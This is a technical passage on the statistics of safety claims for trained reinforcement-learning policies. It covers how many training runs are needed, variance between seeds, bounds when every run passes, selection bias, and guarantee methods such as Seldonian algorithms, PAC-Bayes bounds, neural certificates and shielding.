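In one of the review's own experiments, the researchers trained an agent to look for security flaws in websites, repeating the training 20 times with each of two descriptions of the task. With the original description, the agents found 75.2% of the flaws on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 59.4% to 90.9%. If this is a standard confidence interval for an average, the standard deviation between runs was about 34 percentage points.

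With the revised description, the average rose to 85.3%, with an interval from 76.7% to 94.0%. *SoK* calls the improvement significant, but it could be due to chance even with 20 runs for each description, because the two intervals overlap widely and the difference is only about 1.2 times its standard error.

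## How many training runs a safety claim needs

To estimate how safe a training method is, researchers have to divide their budget between training more policies and testing each one longer. Beyond a certain point, extra testing of the same policies hardly improves the estimate.

### Two terms in one variance

Suppose m independent training runs each produce one policy, and each policy runs for n test episodes. Across the policies the method could produce, the violation probability q(θ) has mean μ and standard deviation τ. If the tests measured each q(θ) exactly, the average over the m runs would have variance τ²/m.

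Real tests are not exact. For a policy with violation probability q, the share of failed episodes has variance q(1 − q)/n. This sampling error is zero on average for every policy, so its variance simply adds to the variance between runs. Averaging over m policies divides both by m:

Var(average) = τ²/m + E[q(1 − q)]/(mn)

Since E[q²] = μ² + τ², the expectation in the sampling term equals μ(1 − μ) − τ².

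If the mean is 0.05, the between-run standard deviation is 0.04, and there are five runs of 1,000 episodes each, the variance of the average has a between-run term of 0.0016/5 = 0.00032 and a sampling term of 0.0459/5,000 = 0.0000092, which is about 35 times smaller. The standard error is 0.018, and would still be 0.018 with unlimited episodes per run. Spreading the same 5,000 episodes over 10 runs reduces it to 0.013, and over 50 runs to 0.006.

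Pooling the 5,000 episodes as if they came from one policy gives a standard error of 0.003, about six times too small.

Training runs cost much more than test episodes, so 50 short tests may not be the best use of a budget. If one training run costs as much as c episodes, the most efficient test length is

n = √(c · E[q(1 − q)] / τ²)

With c = 10,000, this gives about 540 episodes per policy in the example. Any money left over is better spent on another training run.

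In the example, differences between runs cause 97% of the error in the average, because running 1,000 episodes per policy almost eliminates the error from variation within runs. They matter much less to the variance of single episodes. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) adds the variance within seeds to the variance across seeds, which describes how much one episode of one newly trained policy could vary. In the example, this sum is 0.0459 + 0.0016, so differences between runs account for only 3% of it.

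A small between-run variance isn't always a good sign either. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026), which splits performance variance among tasks, configurations, seeds and episodes, notes that a method that always fails varies little between seeds. A method whose policies all crash in every episode would have τ = 0.

With few runs, the uncertainty about τ also widens the confidence interval. The half-width of the usual interval is the standard error times a multiplier from Student's t-distribution. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* gives this multiplier as 4.303 for three runs, 2.262 for ten, and 1.96 for a very large number of runs. For five runs it is 2.776, so the interval in the example is 0 to 0.10.

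Mendi and Bent trained language models in three runs with a reward that counted only correct decisions. The average dependence gap was 0.029, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.26, so the three results don't determine whether the method's average gap is positive.

The t-interval assumes that the results of different runs roughly follow a bell curve. Violation probabilities often don't, since they can't fall below zero and a few runs may be much worse than the rest.

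### Do the policies really differ?

Nobody knows τ in advance, and the measured rates would differ somewhat even if every run had produced the same policy. A chi-square test compares the observed differences with those that sampling error would cause. If run i has xᵢ violations in n episodes, and p̂ is the violation rate over all runs, the test statistic is

X² = Σᵢ (xᵢ − n·p̂)² / (n·p̂·(1 − p̂))

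If all m policies have the same violation probability, X² is about m − 1 on average.

In the MetaDrive tests on the Hard setting, the ten PPO-Lagrangian policies had 158 catastrophes in 500 episodes. If the policies were equally safe, each would be expected to have about 15.8, but the counts ranged from 7 to 30. X² is 34.6, almost four times the expected value of 9, and a value this high would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. For the ten policies with the CLIP bonus, X² is 25.3, and the probability of a value at least that high by chance is about 0.003. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the differences in either group.

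The estimate of τ² is the variance of the measured rates minus the variance expected from sampling error. This calculation gave the earlier estimate of roughly 10 percentage points for the true spread between the PPO-Lagrangian policies.

The chi-square approximation is unreliable when the expected number of violations per run is below about five. An exact test avoids this problem by calculating the probability of each possible table of results if all the policies were equally safe. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) applies one to robot arms that learned to put a ball in a basket by imitating a human operator. The same test works for policies trained by reinforcement learning. Four copies of a policy called SmolVLA, trained on the same 50 demonstrations with different seeds, succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of 10 attempts, which gives p = 0.022. Cowling ran 20 such tests, and four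 had a p-value below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about one.

Cowling also tested some of the trained models twice and showed that some differences between test results don't come from training. A model's two scores differed by 2 out of 10 on average. For another type of policy, Diffusion Policy, the spread between models was 3.0 times what independent attempts would produce, and the spread between repeated tests of the same model was 2.2 times what they would produce. One model scored 7 out of 10 and then, six days later, 2 out of 10. The evidence for extra spread between repeated tests is weak (p = 0.07), but a change in the lighting or the equipment could produce it. A researcher who tested each seed on a different day and never repeated a test would attribute all of the variation to training.

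Recording how each attempt failed also helps. With 200 demonstrations, the four SmolVLA seeds succeeded in 1, 3, 4 and 7 of 10 attempts. They differed mainly because the arm never started moving in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of those attempts, respectively. Once the arm had started, the seeds were about equally successful.

A test that finds no difference doesn't prove that the policies are equally safe. Cowling estimates that four seeds with ten attempts each can reveal only differences as large as 3 against 9. In the example with a mean of 0.05 and a between-run standard deviation of 0.04, 20 episodes per policy would give an X² about 1.6 times its expected value, but five runs would need a ratio of 2.4 for a significant result. With 1,000 episodes per policy, the ratio would be about 35, and the test would almost certainly detect the difference.

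### Planning a comparison

Five runs per method are often too few to compare two methods. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) reports a significant difference between two groups of five runs (p = 0.031), although the groups' true performance was the same. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, also indicated a difference. Henderson and colleagues had found a similar false positive. A 5% significance level allows such a false positive in one out of twenty comparisons between methods that perform equally. Missing a real difference becomes less likely as the number of runs grows.

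*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends starting with a pilot of about ten seeds. The researcher estimates the standard deviation s of the difference between the methods, decides on the smallest difference Δ that would matter, and calculates how many seeds are needed. For an 80% chance of detecting Δ at the 5% level, the standard formula is approximately

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² · s² / Δ²

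The MetaDrive results can serve as a pilot. The catastrophe rates had a standard deviation of 12.9 percentage points for PPO-Lagrangian and 9.4 with the CLIP bonus, so s = √(12.9² + 9.4²) = 16. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 20 runs per method, and detecting 5 points about 80. These figures assume 50 test episodes per policy. Even with unlimited episodes, detecting a 10-point difference would still take about 15 runs per method.

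A pilot can miss the rare bad runs that matter most. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes how DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm, performs very badly in about 5% of runs on PuddleWorld, a simple navigation task. Ten runs miss all of these bad runs about 60% of the time. The researcher then overestimates the average performance and underestimates the variation, so the formula gives too small a number of runs. In this example, about 20 runs were enough to show the variation and 30 to estimate the average. Thirty is still few for a safety study, because that many runs would include no bad ones 21% of the time.

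In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found that most studies used 3 to 10 runs. They trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and then repeatedly drew smaller samples from these runs. Reliable comparisons of median scores took closer to 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers considered sufficient. This number applies to medians over 26 games and doesn't transfer to collision rates on one task. Henderson and colleagues decline to recommend a fixed number of runs, since the answer depends on the spread of results and on the difference one wants to detect.

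### When every run passes

A study may report only verdicts, for example that all five trained policies passed. If a share f of all training runs produces failing policies, m independent runs all pass with probability (1 − f)^m. Setting this probability to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on f:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

| Runs, all passing | Upper limit on the share of failing runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
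| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Five passes out of five are therefore compatible with a method that fails almost half the time. In the earlier example, where one training run in ten produces the dangerous policy θ₂, all five runs would produce the safe policy 59% of the time.

It takes 59 runs to show that at most 5% of training runs fail if none of the 59 fails, and 93 runs if one fails. As with test episodes, the researcher has to choose the stopping rule in advance.

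The table assumes every pass is correct. If the test passes up to 5% of unsafe policies, the limit has to be divided by 0.95, which raises it from 45% to 47% for five runs. An undecided verdict can't count as a pass, but treating it as a failure keeps the limit valid.

The bootstrap doesn't help when all five runs pass, because it resamples the observed runs. Every resample consists of five passes, so the interval for the share of failures is 0 to 0%. Agarwal and colleagues note that bootstrap intervals are too narrow with three runs and are less useful for a single task with few runs. They get more reliable intervals from about ten runs by combining many games, but runs from other tasks can't be used to support a claim about one robot in one task.

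*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training language models, argues that a single seed is sometimes enough. In its example, a result hardly changed when the researchers varied the randomness of the model's answers. It concludes from this that the result is accurate to about two percentage points. That is reasonable for a claim about that one model, but the test can't show what another training run would produce. It also accepts a single seed for measurements such as computing speed, but never for the claim that a method is stable across runs, since only more runs can show how much they differ.

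### Checkpoints of the same run

Saving several checkpoints per run produces more policies with little extra compute, but these policies are not independent. Each checkpoint continues from the weights of the one before, so they all share the same initial weights and early experience. If the first checkpoint has learned to keep away from walls, the next one probably has too.

In the Turtlebot study by Amir and colleagues, 24 of the 260 PPO policies (9.2%) violated none of the three collision properties. If all 260 were independent, the 95% interval for the share of safe policies would be about 6 to 13%. But they came from only 52 seeds, with five checkpoints each. If the checkpoints from a seed always had the same verdict, there would be only 52 independent observations, and the interval would be about 4 to 20%.

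The truth is probably in between. If ρ is the correlation between the verdicts of two checkpoints from the same seed, the 260 policies are worth about

260 / (1 + 4ρ)

independent ones. This gives 260 for ρ = 0, 87 for ρ = 0.5 and 52 for ρ = 1. The published totals don't determine ρ. The 24 safe policies could have come from as few as 5 seeds or as many as 24.

A researcher who has the verdicts for each seed could choose one checkpoint per seed by a rule set beforehand, such as always taking the last. To use all the checkpoints, the researcher could instead bootstrap by drawing whole seeds at random and keeping each seed's five checkpoints together. Chan and colleagues likewise resample whole runs for measures that compare runs.

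The width of the interval matters to an engineer who wants at least one safe policy. If 9.2% of independent runs produce one, the engineer needs 31 runs for a 95% chance of success. The engineer would need only 14 runs if the share were 20%, but 74 if it were 4%.

These figures apply only to policies that passed the 96% success filter before verification. If half of all policies pass this filter, an engineer has to train twice as many. The discarded policies could be safe less often, or more often if many of them stand still.

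### Keeping the policies that pass

When most policies are unsafe, many of those that pass a fairly accurate test can still be unsafe. Suppose 90% of policies are unsafe, close to the 91% of PPO policies that violated a collision property. Suppose also that the test passes 5% of the unsafe policies and all of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 policies, 45 of the 900 unsafe ones pass, as do all 100 safe ones. So 45 of the 145 accepted policies, or 31%, are unsafe, although the test is wrong about only 4.5% of all policies.

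If only 10% of the policies were unsafe, the same test would pass 5 unsafe policies and 900 safe ones, so about 0.6% of the accepted policies would be unsafe. To judge how trustworthy a pass is, one therefore needs to know both the test's error rate and what fraction of the policies produced by the training method are unsafe.

A weak search for failures does much worse. The gradient attack missed a third of the collision violations. If a test misses the same share of unsafe policies, 300 unsafe policies pass along with the 100 safe ones, and 75% of the accepted policies are unsafe.

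A second test on new episodes removes most of the unsafe policies that passed the first by luck. If it has the same error rate as the first and its errors are independent, only about 2 of the 45 unsafe policies pass again, which reduces the unsafe share to roughly 2%. The second test doesn't help if the failure occurs in situations that neither test includes, such as an obstacle shape missing from the simulator.

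Another remedy is a stricter test for each policy. A policy with a violation probability above 1% has less than a 5% chance of completing 299 episodes without a violation. To keep the chance of even one wrong pass among 1,000 candidates below 5%, each test can have an error probability of at most 0.005% under the Bonferroni correction. This takes 986 episodes without a violation, only about three times as many. However, the stricter test rejects more good policies. A policy with a violation probability of 0.1% passes the shorter test 74% of the time and the longer one only 37% of the time.

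A sound verifier never passes a policy that violates the property in the model, so its results need no correction for the number of candidates. When Amir and colleagues used a verifier to select 2 of 780 policies, the 778 rejections didn't make the two passes less reliable. But the rejections do matter for a claim about the training method, and a paper that reported only the two selected policies would mislead readers about the other 778.

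Choosing the model with the best score also tends to overstate how well that model performs. Clary and colleagues explain that this bias grows with the number of models and the variability of their scores, and shrinks with longer tests. If some models vary more than others, the selection also tends to favour the more variable ones. Besides new tests and the Bonferroni correction, they suggest cross-validation, which uses some episodes to choose a model and the rest to estimate its score, then repeats this with the roles swapped.

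The bias can be large enough to reverse a ranking. In published results for the Atari games, the CURL algorithm appeared better than an older one, DER. CURL's evaluation used maximum scores instead of the usual average of scores at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER the same way as CURL, it scored far higher.

### Mean, worst run, quantile or pass rate

Researchers also have to choose which number summarizes their runs. Suppose the two methods in the earlier example each produce ten policies, and the permitted limit on violation probability is 0.01. Nine of method A's policies have a violation probability of 0.006 and one has 0.169, while all of method B's have 0.022.

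| Summary | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Median | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| Average of the worst 20% | 0.088 | 0.022 |
| Worst run | 0.169 | 0.022 |
| Pass rate | 90% | 0% |

The mean is the right choice if every newly trained policy is deployed without an individual check. If a company trains a separate policy for each of 1,000 buildings, the expected number of collisions depends only on the mean, so the two methods are equally dangerous overall. But the mean may not describe any actual policy. For example, none of A's policies has a violation probability near 0.022.

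The pass rate is more useful to a company that checks each policy and discards those that fail. But the pass rate depends on the limit, and method B would look better with a limit of 0.03. Agarwal and colleagues recommend plotting the share of runs above each possible score. A similar plot for violation probabilities would let readers apply their own limits.

Someone who will train once and can't check the result should look at how the worst runs perform. Chan and colleagues measure this with the conditional value at risk, which is the average result in a chosen worst fraction of runs. They also use the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. This range is zero for method A, so by that measure alone its training would look perfectly consistent. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.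 *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) still uses both kinds of measures and notes that consistent methods need fewer training runs to find the best agents.

The interquartile mean leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it for comparing algorithms over many games, where one unusual game can dominate the mean. For safety on a single task, it removes the worst runs, which matter most. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of Cliff World, where a small share of DQN agents, which an interquartile mean would exclude, learned to jump off the cliff at the start of every episode.

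The worst result across runs is easy to understand, but it tends to get worse as a researcher trains more policies, so comparing the worst of 5 runs with the worst of 50 is unfair to the larger study. With m runs, the chance that the next policy will be worse than all of them is at most 1/(m + 1), or about 17% for five runs.

A claim about a quantile avoids this dependence, for example that 90% of runs have a violation probability of at most 0.03. To support such a claim with 95% confidence, a researcher can train 29 policies and use the highest violation probability among them as the limit, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* calls this kind of range a tolerance interval. Unlike a confidence interval for the mean, it doesn't shrink to a point as the number of runs grows, because the policies still differ. If the violation probabilities are estimated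 from simulated episodes, the researcher also has to allow for the sampling error in each estimate.

Agarwal and colleagues ask researchers to publish the results of every run. For a safety study, that would mean reporting each policy's seed, checkpoint, and number of episodes and violations, including for policies that a filter removed.

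## Guarantees that cover the training procedure

If 59 training runs all produce safe policies, a researcher can be 95% confident only that at most 5% of runs would fail. A training procedure can limit the share of runs that produce unsafe policies, without dozens of repeated runs, if it checks its own result and returns nothing when the check fails. Other methods limit the average risk over a distribution of policies, prove that every set of weights within certain ranges is safe, or block dangerous actions no matter which policy is running.

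### Training that may return nothing

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, argue that the designer of a learning algorithm, not its user, should be responsible for preventing harmful results. They call algorithms with such a guarantee Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. If D is the data that the algorithm receives and a(D) is the policy it returns, the requirement is

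Pr[g(a(D)) ≤ 0] ≥ 1 − δ

The user chooses the permitted error probability δ and a function g that is above zero for unacceptable policies. For a robot with a collision limit p, g(θ) could be q(θ) − p. The probability δ is over the random data, so if many engineers each collected new data and ran the algorithm, on average at most a fraction δ of them would get an unacceptable policy.

In a basic version, the algorithm uses 20% of the data to select a candidate and the other 80% for a safety test. It selects the candidate that performs best among those it predicts will pass the test. The safety test then calculates an upper confidence bound on g. If the bound is at most zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found".

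The safety test uses data that was not used to select the candidate policy, so its guarantee holds whichever seed produced the candidate. But if an engineer responds to "No Solution Found" by trying new seeds on the same test data, each attempt can raise the probability of accepting an unsafe policy by as much as δ.

Suppose the collision limit is 0.05, δ is 0.05 and the safety test has 1,000 new episodes. Hoeffding's inequality adds √(ln(1/0.05) / 2,000) = 0.039 to the observed collision rate, so the candidate passes with at most 11 collisions. The exact binomial bound would allow 38. In a simple prediction task, Thomas and colleagues needed about 500,000 data points before their algorithm with Hoeffding's inequality returned a solution more than half the time. A version with Student's t-test, which they call quasi-Seldonian, needed only about 1,500, but the t-test assumes that averages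 follow a bell curve, so its error probability is only approximately δ.

### A test on insulin doses

Thomas and colleagues applied a quasi-Seldonian algorithm to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The insulin dose before each meal depends on two settings, CR and CF:

dose = (blood glucose − target) / CF + carbohydrates / CR

A lower CR means more insulin. For example, a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrates adds 6 units at CR = 10 and 7.1 units at CR = 8.5. Too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar, or hypoglycemia.

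A doctor's initial ranges, 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF, included both nearly optimal and dangerous settings. The patient used a random pair from these ranges each day. The algorithm could keep the ranges or switch to one of 27 smaller regions, each a quarter of the original area. The probability of switching to a region with more hypoglycemia had to be at most 5%.

With only 27 candidates, the algorithm didn't have to split the data. It tested them all on the same days and made each test stricter to allow for the number of tests. It judged each region mainly by the days when the patient's settings happened to fall inside it, which would be about 45 out of 180. A rough model of the patient helped reduce the noise in these estimates.

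Thomas and colleagues repeated the experiment 200 times. A standard algorithm often switched to settings that increased hypoglycemia, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar, while the quasi-Seldonian algorithm never did. The standard algorithm needed about 75 days of data before at least 95% of its choices were safe. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm began to return new settings frequently after 100 to 150 days, so the guarantee required roughly one to three months of extra data.

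With no failures in 200 repetitions, the failure probability for any given amount of data is below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. This result applies to one simulated patient whose days all followed the same random pattern. If a real patient changed diet or fell ill, the earlier days would no longer represent the later ones, and the guarantee would not hold.

The limit δ also applies to all runs, including those that return no policy. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 runs return "No Solution Found" and 100 return a policy. With δ = 0.05, as many as 50 of those 100 policies could be unsafe without exceeding the limit. So a user who receives a policy can't conclude that it is safe with 95% probability.

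### A bound for a distribution of policies

PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) theory gives an upper bound on the average loss of policies drawn from a learned distribution. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) uses it to predict how well robots will perform in new environments, such as rooms with different arrangements of obstacles.

The engineer first chooses a distribution P₀ over policies, called the prior. Training on N sample environments then produces a new distribution P. Let C_S(P) be the average cost in the sample environments and C(P) the expected cost in new ones. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of sample environments,

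C(P) ≤ C_S(P) + √((KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖P₀), measures how far training has moved the distribution away from the prior. The bound requires costs between 0 and 1, sample environments drawn independently from the same distribution as the new ones, and a prior chosen without looking at those samples. The engineer must also be able to run or simulate every policy in every sample environment.

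Suppose training selects one of 148 policies that were equally likely under the prior. The divergence is then ln 148 = 5.0. If the chosen policy collides in 5% of 1,000 sample environments and δ is 0.05, the bound on its collision rate is

0.05 + √((5.0 + 7.1) / 2,000) = 0.128

A tighter but more complicated version of the inequality gives 0.091. Majumdar and colleagues optimize the simpler version during training and report the result from the tighter one.

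The inequality holds for every distribution P at the same time. An engineer can therefore repeat the optimization with many seeds on the same environments and keep the result with the lowest bound, without correcting for the number of attempts. But with neural networks, the engineer has to estimate C_S(P) by sampling weights from P, which adds another error probability that does need that correction.

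With 1,000 sample environments, a simulated ground robot was guaranteed to avoid collisions in at least 87.9% of runs on average. A robot arm trained on 2,000 objects was guaranteed an average success rate of at least 70.6% at grasping new ones. For a small drone, the guarantee from 1,000 simulated environments was 88.6%, and the real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. This result is consistent with the guarantee but is a weak test of it, because true success rates from about 68% to 99% are compatible with 18 successes in 20 trials. The real courses may also have differed from the simulated ones.

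The bound limits only the average over P. If P gives the earlier policy θ₁ a probability of 0.9 and θ₂ a probability of 0.1, a certificate of "at most 0.03" would be correct, although one draw in ten produces the dangerous θ₂. An engineer who draws one policy and installs it permanently needs a separate check of that policy.

Majumdar and colleagues also consider new environments that come from a different distribution, as long as the engineer can put an upper limit on the difference. One form of their inequality adds this limit to the expected value of e^(C − 1), where C is the cost. This expected value is e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 even for a policy that never collides. Unless the engineer rescales the cost, the bound therefore cannot fall below about 0.37, even if the environments haven't changed.

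### Proving a whole range of weights safe

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed value, and it draws a new set of weights every time it chooses an action. The distributions are usually bell curves with no upper or lower limit, so there is always a small chance that the network draws extreme weights and chooses a dangerous action. In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) find ranges within which any combination of weights is safe, then make the network reject weights outside them.

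For example, suppose a car's distance x from the centre of its lane becomes (1.2 − w)·x after each step, where w is a random weight with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If w is always within two standard deviations of the mean, between 0.2 and 2.2, then 1.2 − w is between −1 and 1, so a car that starts within 0.6 metres of the centre stays within 0.6 metres. This proves safety for all these values of w, over any number of steps.

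The interval from −0.6 to 0.6 metres is an invariant. It contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, and the system never leaves it. For harder tasks, Lechner and colleagues train a separate neural network to mark out an invariant. A verifier then searches for permitted weights that would take the system from a state inside the invariant to one outside it. If it finds an example, they train the separate network on that example and run the verifier again. If it finds none, this proves that no sequence of draws from the permitted ranges can lead to an unsafe state.

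Each cell below gives the widest range the verifier proved safe, in standard deviations (σ) on either side of the mean, and the running time.

| Task | Random weights from the second layer on | Random weights in all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable linear system | 2σ / 760 s | 0.5σ / 96 s |
| Inverted pendulum | 2σ / 40 s | 1.5σ / 877 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2σ / 154 s | 1.5σ / 225 s |

For these results, the search for an invariant began with randomly chosen states, each simulated to see whether it led to danger. Without this initial data, the search failed for both collision-avoidance networks. The algorithm returns "unsafe" when it runs out of time, but this only means that it found no proof.

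Even a range of two standard deviations can exclude most of the original distribution. One weight falls inside the range 95% of the time, but 100 independent weights all fall inside only about 1% of the time. The network can redraw the weights that fall outside, so the restriction needn't slow it down much. But the proof applies to the restricted network, not to the one training produced.

A safe range of weights also allows some further training, because an engineer can move the weights back into the range after each update and keep the proof without verifying the policy again. Training from a new seed would probably produce weights far outside that range, and the new policy would need its own proof. The method also requires an environment without randomness, and the three tasks had only two or three state variables.

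Bayesian neural networks can also represent uncertainty about the environment instead of the policy. *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021) uses such a network's predictions to calculate a lower bound on the probability that a given policy reaches its goal while avoiding unsafe states. The paper certifies policies in problems with more than 10 dimensions and uses the bound to find better policies. An extended version, *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), also examines how the approximate methods used to fit the network affect the certificates. This matters because the lower bound may be too high for the real system if the network is overconfident.

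### Using test results during training

*Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) combines reinforcement learning with Bayesian model checking, which estimates from test episodes how likely a policy is to meet a requirement. With a uniform prior on the probability that an episode is safe, the posterior after s safe and v unsafe episodes is a Beta(s + 1, v + 1) distribution. The agent's confidence is the share of this distribution above the required probability.

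Suppose at least 85% of episodes have to be safe. After 19 safe episodes out of 20, the confidence that this requirement is met is 0.845. After 95 out of 100, it is 0.999, although the observed share of safe episodes is 95% in both cases. While the confidence is below a chosen level, such as 0.98, training aims only to reduce the safety cost. Above that level, training gradually gives the reward more weight.

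In one of Belzner and Wirsing's tasks, an agent had to follow a randomly moving particle closely without colliding too often. They repeated the training five times, with 60,000 episodes per run, and tested the current policy for up to 1,000 episodes after every 1,000 episodes of training. Confidence that the policy met the requirement rose during training, but the algorithm could still produce policies that violated it. Staying closer to the particle earns more reward but makes collisions more likely, so training pushes the policy towards the limit on collisions. In a second task, the agent had to reach a target while avoiding a moving obstacle. Taking the quickest route also left less time for a collision, and the agents easily met the requirement.

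The confidence calculated during training combines episodes from many different policies, so it is not a guarantee. If early policies were safe in 99% of 10,000 episodes and the current one in only 60% of the next 1,000, the overall share would still be 95%. The calculated confidence that the agent met the 85% requirement would be almost 100%. In the obstacle task, poor early policies instead made the confidence too low.

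Belzner and Wirsing point out that the separate tests don't have this problem, because the policy stays fixed while they run. However, the tests stop as soon as they reach the required confidence, which makes false passes more likely.

### Learning a policy together with its proof

A supermartingale certificate can bound the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state in a random environment. It is a function V that gives every state a nonnegative value, and this value never increases on average from one step to the next. If V is at most 1 in every starting state and at least 100 in every unsafe state, that probability is at most 1/100.

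For example, suppose V = 1 in the robot's current state. With probability 0.002, the next step leads to a collision, where V = 100. Otherwise it leads to a state where V = 0.8. The average is 0.2 + 0.798 = 0.998, so V meets the condition in this state. If the robot also has to reach a target, V must fall on average by some minimum amount each step until the robot gets there, which rules out a robot that stays safe but never arrives.

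*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) describes a method that trains one network for the policy and another for the function V. A verifier checks the conditions and returns any counterexamples, which are used to adjust the training of both networks. This repeats until the verifier proves that the conditions hold or time runs out. *Verification in the Loop* (2021) presents a related method that doesn't use a function like V. The verifier calculates which states the system could reach under the policy, and the method adjusts the policy accordingly.

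With a sound verifier, the training procedure never accepts a policy that is unsafe in the model, whatever the seed. Runs can still differ in how long they take and whether they return a policy at all. Suppose 30% of runs return a policy after one hour and the rest stop after three hours without returning one. An engineer who repeats the training until it succeeds needs an average of 8 hours. If 90% of runs succeeded, the average would be 1 hour and 20 minutes.

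A success rate can only be estimated roughly from a few runs. For example, 20 of Bacci's 22 cruise control agents passed, which is compatible with success rates from 71% to 99% if the agents count as independent runs of one method.

The verifier checks a grid of points and uses a limit on how steeply the networks' outputs can change to cover the infinitely many states in between. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) therefore encourages gentle slopes during training, which allows a coarser grid. The number of grid points still grows quickly with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six.

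Strict safety limits can make the slopes steeper. For a risk of one in a million, V has to rise from 1 in the starting states to a million in the unsafe ones. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) describes a network that learns the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to about 14.

The proof also depends on an accurate formula for the environment, since V may increase on average if the wheels slip more often than the formula specifies.

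### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield checks each action before it takes effect and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two ways to do this. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or let the agent choose freely and replace its choice only if it is unsafe.

For a policy with action probabilities, *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) gives the formula

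π_S(a|s) = π(a|s) · S(s, a) / Z

S(s, a) is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a blocked one, and Z is the total probability of the permitted actions. If the shield blocks every action, a default policy takes over.

Suppose that at an obstacle, θ₁ moves forward with probability 0.01, left with 0.09 and right with 0.90, while the probabilities for θ₂ are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Turning is harmless in this example, so a shield that blocks "forward" at obstacles reduces both collision probabilities to zero. The shield raises the share of training runs that produce a safe policy from 90% to 100% without changing the training.

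The policies can still differ in performance. With the shield, θ₁ turns right 91% of the time and θ₂ only 14%. If the robot needs 10 steps to reach the target after a right turn and 30 after a left turn, θ₁ needs about 12 steps on average and θ₂ about 27. Another seed might produce a policy that turns in circles forever without hitting anything.

The safety result applies to the policy and the shield together. An agent that trains with a shield may never experience the consequences of a dangerous action, so it gets little training signal to avoid one. If an engineer removes the shield after training, the policy needs a new check.

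*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that automatically builds shields for small grid worlds. The software generates a model for PRISM, calculates the risk of every action in every state, and blocks actions whose risk is above a threshold. In one task, an agent has to cross slippery ground near lava, and the threshold determines how far from the lava it has to stay. The researchers trained agents without a shield and with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001.

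A threshold above zero doesn't necessarily limit the risk over a whole episode to that value. The software calculates the risk of each action by assuming that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. Suppose a step beside the lava has a 1% chance of a fall, and the agent could then move away without further risk. A shield with a threshold of 0.01 permits this step every time. An agent that takes it 100 times falls in with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%, while another seed might produce an agent that never goes near the lava. In a second task, where an opponent tries to catch the agent, the researchers used a threshold of zero and assumed the worst possible opponent. If the model is right, this shield prevents capture whatever policy the agent learns.

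If the shield's model is wrong, the shield can fail for every seed at once. Suppose that turning at an obstacle causes a collision 1% of the time because the wheels slip, but the model treats turning as harmless. Shielded versions of θ₁ and θ₂ both turn every time, so each collides with probability 0.03 over three steps, three times the permitted 0.01. More training runs would give the same collision probability, and their agreement could be mistaken for evidence that the policies are reliably safe. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* also describes the opposite error, in which an inaccurate shield blocks safe actions that the best policy would use.
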